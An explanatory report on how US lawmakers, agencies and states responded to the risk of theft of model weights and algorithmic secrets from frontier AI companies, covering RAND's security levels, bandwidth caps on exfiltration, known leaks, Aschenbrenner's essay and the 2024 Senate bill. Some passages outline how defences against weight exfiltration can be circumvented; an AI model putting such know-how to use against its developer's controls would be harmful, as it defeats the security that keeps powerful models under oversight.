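# How US lawmakers and state governments responded to the risk of theft and espionage at frontier AI companies

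## What can be stolen from an AI company and how protection is graded

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since 2024, members of the US Congress, federal agencies and state legislatures have responded to the risk of theft from these companies with bills, orders, inquiries and laws. They are concerned about thieves ranging from foreign intelligence services to disgruntled employees. Much of the argument over these measures depends on what a thief would take and how strong a company's defences must be to stop a given kind of thief.

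### Weights, insights and copied abilities

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests and ban abusive customers, but it has no such control over a stolen copy. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, made the same point about models whose developers publish the weights, saying that anyone who downloads one can get around its safeguards.

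Stealing a model also saves the thief the cost of training it. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report whose terms most later discussion uses, the US nonprofit research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), according to the estimate RAND used.

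Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how for building better models, such as the design of the network or a recipe for cleaning training data. In a second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. An adversary that had learned the technique before its publication would not have gained a working model, but could have improved every model it trained afterwards. A stolen insight does little for someone without chips, data and engineers, though that person can still sell it to someone who has them. A well-equipped rival gains a lot, because better algorithms reduce the computing power a model needs. Between 2012 and 2023, they halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance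 about every eight months.

A rival can also copy a model's abilities without breaking into anything. In distillation, it collects the model's answers to many questions and trains its own model on them. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University noted in testimony to a congressional commission that Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic have all accused China of this (Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*). He was unsure whether US law on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage forbids it.

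In the same testimony, Lohn said China's incentives to steal American models are mixed, because Chinese developers compete mainly on cheap, freely available models that are good enough for many uses. But some American models now offer a direct advantage in hacking. Outsiders could not simply try one of them, Anthropic's Mythos, in April 2026, so Lohn argued that China would have to steal it to learn what it can do.

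These targets need different defences. Weights are stored in known places and few people need to read the whole file, so a company can confine them to a small number of servers and monitor what data leaves them. Insights are partly in people's heads, so protecting them means controlling who learns what. A distiller looks like a customer, so the company has to detect it by its pattern of use or limit how much each account can query the model. A law that compels companies to harden their servers could therefore do a lot to prevent the theft of weights but almost nothing to prevent distillation.

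### Why the size of a model helps its defenders

As an illustration, the weights of a model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, occupy about one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A link that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) per second can move them in about 2.2 hours, so an intruder could copy the whole model overnight. If the company caps outgoing traffic at ten megabits per second, the same transfer takes a little over nine days, which gives the security team more time to notice it.

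Such a cap leaves room for a good deal of legitimate business, because text is tiny compared with model weights. Ten megabits per second is around 200,000 English words per second, at six bytes a word. But a thief can halve the transfer time by storing each parameter in half a byte, with some loss of quality, and the cap doesn't stop anyone from walking out with a storage drive.

Anthropic introduced a preliminary version of this defence in May 2025, when it released its Claude Opus 4 model. Its systems can block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests that weights are being sent out. The company expects to eventually lower the limits enough that a thief would struggle to get the weights out undetected, even after compromising much of its network. Anthropic also reported that setting limits had the side benefit of making it work out where its data was flowing.

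Experts whom RAND consulted disagreed about limits on output rate. Some thought them incredibly useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous to legitimate use. Whether limits are practical presumably depends on the system. It is easy to throttle a server that only returns text to customers, but not researchers who move large files between clusters all day.

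### RAND's five levels for model weights

For a 2024 report, RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier companies and six government specialists in information security. From these interviews and published cases, they compiled 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four of the categories are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining the system that controls access, and bypassing that system. The other five are attacks specific to AI software, difficult forms of access to data or networks (such as wiretaps), physical intrusion, tampering through suppliers, and human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and planted job candidates. Strong defences in one category do not make up for a gap in another, so a company with excellent software security can still lose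 its weights to a bribed administrator.

RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation and defined a security level for each. The levels are cumulative.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of one operation | Examples of what RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, commercial security products, basic staff training |
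| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Software that lets staff use weights without copying them, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
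| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage, limits on output rate built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for Top Secret material, eight independent layers |

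The big step is from SL3 to SL4. RAND judged eight of the 38 attack vectors likely infeasible for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for states, so a company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defence against those eight. At SL4, a company can no longer trust general-purpose hardware or software assurances at the critical points and has to build some protections into specialised equipment. RAND called SL5 "currently not possible" in 2024, and reaching it would probably require help from the national security agencies.

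RAND's claims about protection also get weaker at higher levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs. An SL4 system can likely thwart most standard state operations, and RAND estimated that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 of those a year. An SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority ones. A system that thwarts most attempts may still be breached, because attackers can try again. If each of 20 independent attempts had a 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 64% of the time.

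Experts broadly agreed on the lower two levels. Their views on the upper two ranged from thinking SL3 measures would suffice against everyone to thinking no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND warned that the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, though they borrow from existing ones. The SL3 benchmark includes a federal standard for protecting sensitive government information on contractors' systems, and looks ahead to the top tier of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, the Pentagon's scheme for its suppliers.

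### The extension to algorithmic insights

Most insights lack the protection that weights get from their size. Ten kilobytes of notes would cross the capped ten-megabit link in 0.008 seconds. Participants in RAND's later study pointed out that the attention mechanism, the idea behind nearly all current language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

That study, published by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues in July 2026, kept the five attacker classes and the nine categories, and listed 44 attack vectors. Six are new and specific to insights, including former employees, conversations steered to draw out secrets, and people reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The evidence is again expert judgement, this time from a workshop and follow-up work with 20 specialists. They rated human intelligence the most serious threat. They also considered several routes feasible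 even for amateurs, because exploiting exposed passwords and misconfigured systems depends more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

Insights are also harder to contain because they exist in many copies, as code on laptops, documents, chat messages, and memories. Many more people need them, because engineers cannot apply a technique they don't know about. Lohn added that companies that want AI agents to do their work are now writing down knowledge that only experienced employees used to have, which makes it easier for hackers to steal.

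The five insight levels therefore rely on compartmentalisation, or dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At the second level, companies informally limit sensitive research to the teams that need it. The third level adds formal compartments with lists of authorised people, and the fourth separates them cryptographically so that even a planted employee can reach only one area. At the fifth level, staff may not work in more than one of the top compartments or work on protected insights from home. Their travel is restricted, and they may be housed on site.

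AI researchers make progress partly by combining ideas from different areas, so these rules would slow the work they are meant to protect. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on SL5, argued in a 2025 talk (Thiergart (2025), in *Security*) that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of government programmes would place a prohibitive burden on AI companies. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues largely accepted both the burden and the security need, but disagreed about whether the need justified the burden. The framework lets each company decide, and a company might reasonably protect its weights at the fourth level and its insights at the second.

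### What is known about companies' present security

Public estimates of companies' security levels are few and rough. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk from 2024, put most companies at SL2 to SL3. In May 2025 Thiergart thought most were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on parts of SL4 and some companies much lower. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) described the frontier companies as broadly equivalent to SL3. If these estimates are right, security improved modestly over two years and would still not reliably stop a capable state.

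These estimates are weak evidence. They come from different people with no common method, and Thiergart said that the companies do not state their levels publicly. SL3 alone contains dozens of measures, and a company might have most of them but lack a crucial one.

Companies' own documents are more specific but still leave large gaps. Anthropic has described more than 100 security controls around its weights, including a requirement that two people authorise access. According to its full report on these protections, they are meant to defend against "non-state threat actors", a goal close to SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* credited the company with some measures nearer to SL4. Anthropic allows only approved programs to run, and it limits outgoing data, though with network controls rather than the hardware that RAND's benchmark specifies.

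The most recent evidence is Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated on 19 October 2026, in which the company aims to complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. In May it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments, without matching physical security, to test how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. The public version omits details, partly to avoid helping attackers. That reason is sensible, but the omissions prevent outsiders from checking the company's progress.

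RAND measured attackers by staff and budget in 2024, but AI lets them do more with the same resources. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reported that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it had fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours. A company that could stop a ten-person criminal group in 2024 may need stronger defences to stop the same group now.

### Known thefts and leaks

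By 2024, at least one model that was among the world's best when it came out had leaked irreversibly, and RAND thought there was arguably a second. It cited Meta's language model, which appeared online in March 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. The public learned of both because they leaked onto the open internet, whereas a spy service that copied a model would have every reason to keep it secret.

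Later incidents at frontier companies have involved access or code. In April 2026 Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at outside data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to use models beyond their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the flaw remained open for several weeks, and the company found that nobody had taken weights or breached its core networks. A month earlier, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool.

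The short list of known thefts is weak evidence that few have happened. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Which bodies can act

Congress has the widest reach, since it can bind every frontier developer by statute. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven existing US security regimes in fields such as nuclear power and chemicals. They concluded that legally binding standards would give the most protection and place the heaviest burden on industry. In their version, a new institute in the Commerce Department would inspect companies and penalise those that fall short.

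The Commerce Department already houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports. The National Security Agency (NSA) has an Artificial Intelligence Security Center that can pass warnings to companies and learn from the attacks those companies see. The Pentagon can use its leverage as a customer to write security terms into its contracts. But Mitch and colleagues noted that federal purchasing reaches only companies that want the government's business, and that strict terms may put them off. Lohn suggested that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency might be able to order AI companies to adopt security measures, much as a sister agency has done for pipelines and railways.

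States can legislate for companies that do business within their borders, and California and New York have done so. Lohn found the security provisions in their laws generic and abstract, and wanted a more specific federal rule. Congress could preempt the state laws, whether or not it replaced them with stronger security requirements.

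## The 2024 warnings about security at AI companies

RAND published its report on securing model weights in May 2024, after an interim version in 2023. Its scale of security levels became popular among people already working on the problem. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, related the security levels in its own safety framework to RAND's. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI had fired that April, recommended the report as the best public resource on the subject.

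Aschenbrenner then brought the subject to a much larger audience. On 4 June he published Situational Awareness, a 165-page essay forecasting that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do complex knowledge work at least as well as people, could arrive by 2027. In a chapter called "Lock Down the Labs", he warned that American companies were about to lose this technology to the Chinese state. The same day, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released an interview in which Aschenbrenner said his complaints about security had contributed to his firing.

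On 4 July the New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023. According to The Star's reprint, *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), the hacker copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology, but did not get into the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI. Executives told staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public, reasoning that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and they did not inform the FBI.

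The thief took algorithmic insights but no weights. If the executives were right about who it was, someone with far fewer resources than a state had reached internal discussions of new technology. The executives may have been wrong, and it's hard to see how they could have been confident without a law enforcement investigation.

### The security memo and the firing

Aschenbrenner told Patel that he wrote an internal memo in 2023 calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" against foreign theft of weights or key algorithmic secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of leaders, who mostly said it was helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. By his account, the board then pressed the leadership about security, the leadership was unhappy with him, and human resources gave him a formal warning. He said someone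 in that department told him it was racist to worry about Chinese espionage.

The Times reported that Aschenbrenner sent the memo to the board after the breach. His own account, that he had written the memo earlier, is consistent with this if the breach was the incident he meant.

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner for leaking. When The Information first reported the firing, it was unclear what he had leaked. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) cited The Information for the claim that the alleged leak went to journalists. Aschenbrenner said instead that he had shared a brainstorming document about safety and security with three outside researchers, after removing a reference to a future computing cluster, and that such sharing was normal at the company. When he asked what was confidential in it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.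 He thought the company had already made that timescale public.

He also said that OpenAI told him it was firing him rather than giving him a warning because it had already warned him over the memo. Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised, that they "did not lead to his separation", and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

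No public document settles the matter. Aschenbrenner's account is detailed but rests on his word, while OpenAI's denial is short and does not address the alleged warning. He turned down close to $1 million in equity because he did not want to sign the agreement that came with it, which is some evidence that he cared about being able to speak. But he also had a financial interest in the essay's success, because he launched a hedge fund based on its thesis at the same time.

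The alleged warning seems more important for policy than the exact grounds for the firing. If his account of it is accurate, OpenAI disciplined an employee for taking a security problem to its own board, and outsiders would have little chance of hearing about such problems. The day after the interview, a group of current and former OpenAI employees called for stronger whistleblower protections, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*.

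### The argument of "Lock Down the Labs"

Aschenbrenner conceded that stealing the weights of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, would not help China much. He worried about a later model that could do AI research by itself. If China stole that model just as the model became useful, he argued, China could run many copies to improve its own AI, and the American lead would vanish. The two countries would then be racing, with little time for safety work. He also feared that terrorists or rogue states would get hold of such a model.

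He thought algorithmic secrets were even more urgent. By his rough estimate, better algorithms make AI training about 3.2 times as efficient each year. (The halving time of eight months that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite implies a factor of 2.8.) At his rate, a two-year lead in algorithms is worth a computing cluster ten times as large, and a four-year lead one 100 times as large. He guessed that US restrictions on chip sales had raised the cost of computing for Chinese companies about threefold. On these numbers, leaking a single year of algorithmic progress would cancel the effect of the restrictions.

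Aschenbrenner gave a second reason to value secrets. He expected companies to run out of new text to train on, after which larger clusters alone would not produce better models. The leading companies were working on ways around this, such as having models learn by trial and error or from data that other models generate. A country without those methods would be unable to keep improving its models.

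He expected secrets to leak before weights because he thought the methods for building an AGI were already being developed, while its weights did not exist yet. Companies had a few years to prepare to protect the weights, though he thought they would need all of that time. He predicted that the key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. As evidence, he cited thousands of people with access, hardly any background checks, sensitive material on easily hacked online services, and researchers who talked at parties. He also pointed to the engineer charged with taking AI code from Google, who had allegedly evaded its monitoring by pasting the code into a notes application and exporting it as PDF files.

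Most of this is an insider's impression, unsupported by measurement. It is also bleaker than the 2024 estimate of SL2 to SL3, although that estimate was about weights. Aschenbrenner did think the secrets could be protected, since perhaps only dozens of people at a company need the key details of a given breakthrough, and quantitative trading firms manage to protect ideas that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation.

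Next, he argued that people underrate state intelligence services. He listed operations in which states or less capable attackers had hacked phones without the owner clicking on anything, broken into an atomic weapons programme's isolated network, and inserted malicious code into widely used software. He expected AGI to become the top priority of every intelligence agency once governments understood what it meant, with billions of dollars and thousands of people devoted to the effort.

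Aschenbrenner therefore concluded that companies could not defend against state espionage alone. He cited an unnamed security expert who thought that China could probably still steal the weights after a crash security programme by private companies, if it made the theft its top priority. The expert thought that getting the probability below 10% would take something like a government project. The government can vet staff intensely, threaten leakers with prison and draw on the NSA's knowledge of state attacks. Aschenbrenner wanted isolated data centres guarded like military bases, including those that serve finished models, and researchers working in rooms built for classified material. He admitted that the government's own record was imperfect, and his list of successful espionage operations includes the theft of 22 million of its security clearance files.

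He made these demands in two stages. Companies could immediately adopt the practices of secretive hedge funds, which he thought would probably be enough against ordinary economic espionage. They would then adopt the extreme measures over the next couple of years, in cooperation with the government. The proposal is therefore more reasonable than its rhetoric suggests, because the first stage requires neither new law nor agreement about AGI.

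Aschenbrenner also addressed the objection that security slows research. He wrote that a single company that accepts a 10% slowdown may lose to its rivals, but the country is better off keeping 90% of its progress as an advantage than keeping none. This comparison assumes that everything leaks without strict security and nothing leaks with it. Suppose instead that companies would keep 60% of their advances secret without strict rules, and that the rules would raise this to 80% but slow research by 30%. Companies would then have slightly fewer secret advances than without the rules (56% of the original rate of progress, against 60%). The case for the harshest measures depends on these numbers, and I don't know of any good estimate of them.

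### Replies at the time

During the interview, Patel pressed Aschenbrenner on the value of secrets. He asked why Chinese researchers couldn't work out a breakthrough for themselves if it fits on the back of a napkin, and what a spy would copy if it depends on a few people's intuition. Aschenbrenner replied that the basic approach is quick to communicate but making it work takes a lot of details. This is a fair answer to the second question but a weaker one to the first, because capable researchers who know roughly what works can often find the details on their own.

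In *AI Timelines and National Security*, an article for the legal and security publication Lawfare, Kannegieter (2024) disputed Aschenbrenner's AI timeline. Aschenbrenner had assumed that models could reason and would stop making things up, and that companies would overcome the shortage of data. Kannegieter thought each assumption went beyond the evidence. GPT-4 solved fewer than 10% of arithmetic problems once the numbers reached five digits, and the best AI score on a set of abstract puzzles was 43%, against a human average of 84%. Surveyed researchers estimated a 50% chance that work like AI research would be automated by around 2060.

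Kannegieter worried mainly about what officials would do if they believed the essay. Leaders who think a contest for survival will be over in three years can justify almost anything, including nationalising companies, excluding foreign researchers and banning some large models. With another decade, they could work on safety and on trust between governments.

The technical half of this criticism has held up poorly. Within months of the essay, OpenAI released a model that reasons at length before answering. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a scorecard on a personal blog, found that by May 2026 most of the essay's forecasts about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on track. On one graduate-level science test, the best score rose from about 60% to 94%. The warning about panic does not depend on those details and still applies to the most expensive proposals. It is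 a weak objection to the first stage of Aschenbrenner's plan, because better protection against ordinary espionage is worth having even if AGI is decades away.

Others doubted that theft would do much harm yet. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times in June 2024 that its latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful in someone else's hands. The newspaper also reported that Chinese systems were nearly as powerful as the leading American ones, which would leave less to steal. Federal and California law prohibited OpenAI from refusing to employ people because of their nationality, and policy researchers had warned that barring foreign talent could significantly slow American AI. Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, said the company needed the best minds and had to work out the risks that came with them.

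*How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025), a Fortune profile of the essay's author, quoted an AI governance expert who considered the essay a big achievement in packaging ideas that were already common inside the leading companies. Many AI safety researchers, who had argued for caution, felt betrayed because they thought he had turned their arguments into an investment pitch and encouraged a race with China. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had overlapped with him at OpenAI, admired the essay but feared that it would be used by people who wanted to speed up AI regardless of the consequences.

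Even Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and prominent supporter of faster AI development, supported the claim about weak security. Aschenbrenner quoted him as saying he assumed that China was already downloading all American AI research and code every night. Andreessen gave no evidence of an actual theft.

### What members of Congress asked OpenAI

Eighteen days after the Times story, five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They were Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King. Most of their 12 questions concerned safety testing and the treatment of employees, but two dealt with security:

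- Did OpenAI have procedures for employees to raise concerns about cybersecurity and safety, how did it address those concerns, and had employees raised any about its cybersecurity practices?
- What protections did it have or plan to have against "malicious actors or foreign adversaries" stealing a model, research or intellectual property?

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July, almost two weeks before the deadline. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), he said that employees had ways to raise concerns about safety practices and that a new safety and security committee was reviewing the company's processes. He also promised to keep OpenAI's commitment to devote 20% of computing resources to safety research, and said that the company would not enforce most agreements that barred staff from criticising it. Bloomberg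 did not report any answer about how OpenAI would prevent theft or whether employees had complained about cybersecurity.

This is only weak evidence that OpenAI avoided the questions, because a news summary can leave things out. Knight had told the Times slightly more, saying that OpenAI began investing in security years before it released ChatGPT, and Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, had joined its board and the new committee. None of this would let a senator judge whether the company could stop a foreign intelligence service. The senators' letter had no legal force, so OpenAI could choose how much to disclose.

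Two more letters that summer focused on whether employees could raise concerns. Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote to OpenAI on 1 August about its non-disclosure agreements and how it policed its own safety. A week later, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked the company about its protections for whistleblowers and against conflicts of interest, as The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI’s safety record* (2024) reported. They wanted to judge whether federal intervention might be necessary.

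### The evidence that the warnings moved officials

The clearest link is between the breach and the senators, who cited the Times story about it in a footnote to their question about theft. They did not cite Aschenbrenner's essay, but the story described his memo to the board, and their question about whether employees had raised cybersecurity concerns closely fits that episode. His complaint probably reached them at least partly through the newspaper.

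There is less evidence that the essay itself had an influence. Ivanka Trump, whose father returned to the presidency in January 2025, praised it on social media. Goldman reported that policymakers and national security officials passed it around and that Aschenbrenner held private discussions with some policymakers, but named none who changed a decision because of it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the US might secure a national AI effort, links to the essay, to Ivanka Trump's post and to the 2024 annual report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. The commission, which advises Congress, had called for a government-led AI project, but the links do not show that it relied on the essay.

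Other supposed signs of the influence of Aschenbrenner's essay show only that similar views appeared after it. In January 2025 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's departing national security adviser, warned in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI was developing in private hands, outside government and security clearances. Aschenbrenner had made much the same complaint seven months earlier. But Sullivan had access to classified intelligence and has said that he met the leaders of all the frontier companies, along with sceptical technologists and investors. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reported that members of a House committee on China had discussed superintelligence as an existential threat. The article credited them with "situational awareness", but their quoted remarks do not mention the essay.

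Concern in Congress also predates 2024. In July 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary safety and security commitments to the White House. That September, Jeff Alstott of RAND testified at a Senate hearing on technology and national security (U.S. Senate, *Advanced Technology*, 2023). Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Romney was unusually direct about the testimony's influence on him, but Alstott had testified about existential and biological risks, and Romney was not speaking about stolen model weights.

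Critics thought testimony like this came from an organised, well-funded effort. Politico's 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, traced money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Through the Horizon Institute, a nonprofit it had helped create, the foundation paid for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It gave RAND $5.5 million for work on AI risks and $10 million for biosecurity in spring 2023, and had earlier given a Georgetown research centre $97 million. In April 2023 Alstott wrote that he had shared a proposal for licensing advanced AI with about 40 congressional staffers.

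Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the network would draw attention away from harms such as bias and misinformation, and that licensing would entrench the leading companies. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, one of those companies. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement for congressional fellows a conflict of interest. RAND responded that its rules prevent funders from influencing its findings. Horizon said it does not pursue particular policies, and Open Philanthropy said financial gain did not motivate it or its grantees.

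Senator Ted Cruz made a similar complaint in letters to federal agencies in 2024. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that Jason Matheny had brought Benjamin Buchanan, a member of the Georgetown centre's staff, into the Biden White House, where Buchanan helped design the restrictions on chip exports. Matheny was the centre's founding director and is now RAND's chief executive. Buchanan said he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The newspaper noted that such ties do not prove that donors dictated anyone's views, since donors often support people who already agree with them.

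I find this record stronger evidence of influence than anything about the essay, because it identifies people, payments and meetings. It documents access, mostly on licensing, biosecurity and chips, but does not show that the network produced the later proposals on theft. When several think tanks with the same large funder agree that a risk is serious, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups. Aschenbrenner had worked for a different foundation in the same philanthropic movement, effective altruism, but many safety researchers were angry about his essay, which makes a coordinated campaign seem unlikely.

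### The essay's political forecasts by 2026

Aschenbrenner expected the government to take charge of frontier AI by 2027 or 2028, with Congress spending trillions of dollars and democratic allies joining a coalition. Dubach found that little of this had happened by 21 May 2026. The companies had not merged into a national project, Congress had not appropriated the money, and the coalition did not exist. Some policy had moved the other way. The Trump administration scrapped a broad rule on chip exports in May 2025, approved large chip sales to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia that November, and in December said Nvidia could sell some advanced chips to China in return for 25% of the revenue.

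Events have moved somewhat in the direction he predicted. A presidential order in November 2025 invoked the Manhattan Project in describing a programme of AI-assisted science at national laboratories, and Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Some of his deadlines have not yet passed, so the forecast could still prove more accurate than it now looks.

Aschenbrenner's prediction that key breakthroughs would leak to China by mid-2026 is harder to judge. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong reasoning model, only months after OpenAI's first. Dubach took this as evidence that algorithms spread through published papers and reverse engineering. He argued that the comparison with nuclear secrecy fails because governments cannot control ideas the way they could control uranium and plutonium. China did get the method quickly, as Aschenbrenner feared,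 but R1's release does not show that anyone stole it. If rivals can rediscover methods this fast, tighter security at the companies would delay them less than he thought.

Dubach's scorecard stops just before 12 June 2026, when the administration took the much more forceful step of suspending two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This fits Aschenbrenner's expectation that the state would assert control over frontier AI, although suspending a model is very different from guarding the company that built it. In an August letter from the U.S. Senate (2026), lawmakers complained that sudden disruptions and an opaque process could push customers towards Chinese models, exposing those customers to espionage and intellectual property theft.

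## The first federal proposals, a 2024 Senate bill and a presidential memorandum

In April 2024, seven weeks before Aschenbrenner published his essay, four senators proposed requiring frontier developers to protect their models from theft. Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran (Republicans), Jack Reed (a Democrat) and Angus King (an independent) sent an outline to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group, and turned it into a bill that December. Between the outline and the bill, President Biden issued a memorandum in which he directed government agencies to help the companies but imposed no duties on the companies.

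### The April framework

The senators worried mainly about misuse. They wanted to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats from models more advanced than any yet built, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jack Reed. Their proposal, *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), is available in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold taken from Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

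Under the framework, a developer would notify an oversight body before training such a model and obtain a licence before releasing it. The licence would set how widely the developer could share the model, so anyone might get the weights of a low-risk model, but only vetted customers could use a riskier one. Developers would also have to follow cybersecurity standards to prevent leaks and theft. Theft mattered even to senators who were thinking about weapons, because vetting customers achieves little if someone else can copy the model.

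The framework left open whether the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency or a new interagency committee would handle oversight. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned about humans losing control of AI, praised the plan in its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024). But it wanted the senators to also cover autonomous systems that could cause catastrophes even when their users mean well.

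### What the bill would have required

On 19 December the four senators and Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, introduced S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. It kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. To be covered, a model also had to be available to users in the United States and be either general-purpose or designed for work in biology, chemistry, nuclear technology or hacking.

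That last condition could exclude the kind of model whose theft Aschenbrenner feared most, one that a company had only just begun using for its own research and that might have no outside users. The bill counted anyone who started a training run for a covered model as a developer, which suggests that the sponsors meant to include unreleased models, but the wording is unclear. The exclusion would matter less for a company that already had one covered model on the market, since its security duties were not limited to that model.

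The bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office, led by a Senate-confirmed under secretary with national security experience. Eight agencies, including BIS and the NSA, would each have lent it at least one employee. The office could have hired up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules, and the bill would have authorised $50 million for it.

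The director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, rather than the new office, would "develop or identify" standards to safeguard model weights and other sensitive information, in coordination with the NSA, the under secretary and the government's standards institute. Developers would have to implement the standards and report to the office on how they had done so.

The bill imposed a firm duty but left almost all of its details undecided. It did not specify which kind of thief the standards should stop, so the agency could have chosen a level close to RAND's SL2 or to SL4. It set a one-year deadline for the office's model testing standards but none for its security standards. The office could create ways to verify what developers reported, but did not have to. The phrase "other sensitive information" is broad enough to include algorithmic insights, though it is unclear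 whether cybersecurity standards would have extended to background checks or to what researchers tell their friends.

Other businesses had lighter duties:

- **Data centres.** The owner of a site capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, with fast internal connections for training covered models, would report its location and ownership. Running at full theoretical speed, such a site would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in about 12 days. The owner would not have to guard it any better.
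- **Chip sellers and cloud providers.** They would verify foreign customers, recording their names, internet addresses and ultimate owners and where they planned to use the product. They would also have to identify and report customers who might threaten national security. These checks could make it harder for a thief to rent hardware for running a stolen model, but would not prevent the theft.

The sponsors replaced the framework's licence with a review and dropped its requirement for notice before training. A developer would test its model for the listed dangers and send in the results, which the under secretary could choose to review within 90 days. The office could then prohibit a release if its risks were insufficiently mitigated. The Office of Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* described this as a presumption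 of approval and compared it to the government's screening of foreign investments.

Under the bill, a company that broke any of the rules, including the security standards, could be fined up to $1 million a day. At the maximum rate, the fines would take 78 days to reach $78 million, RAND's figure for the cost of training GPT-4. Only people who knowingly released a model that the office had prohibited could be imprisoned, for up to ten years.

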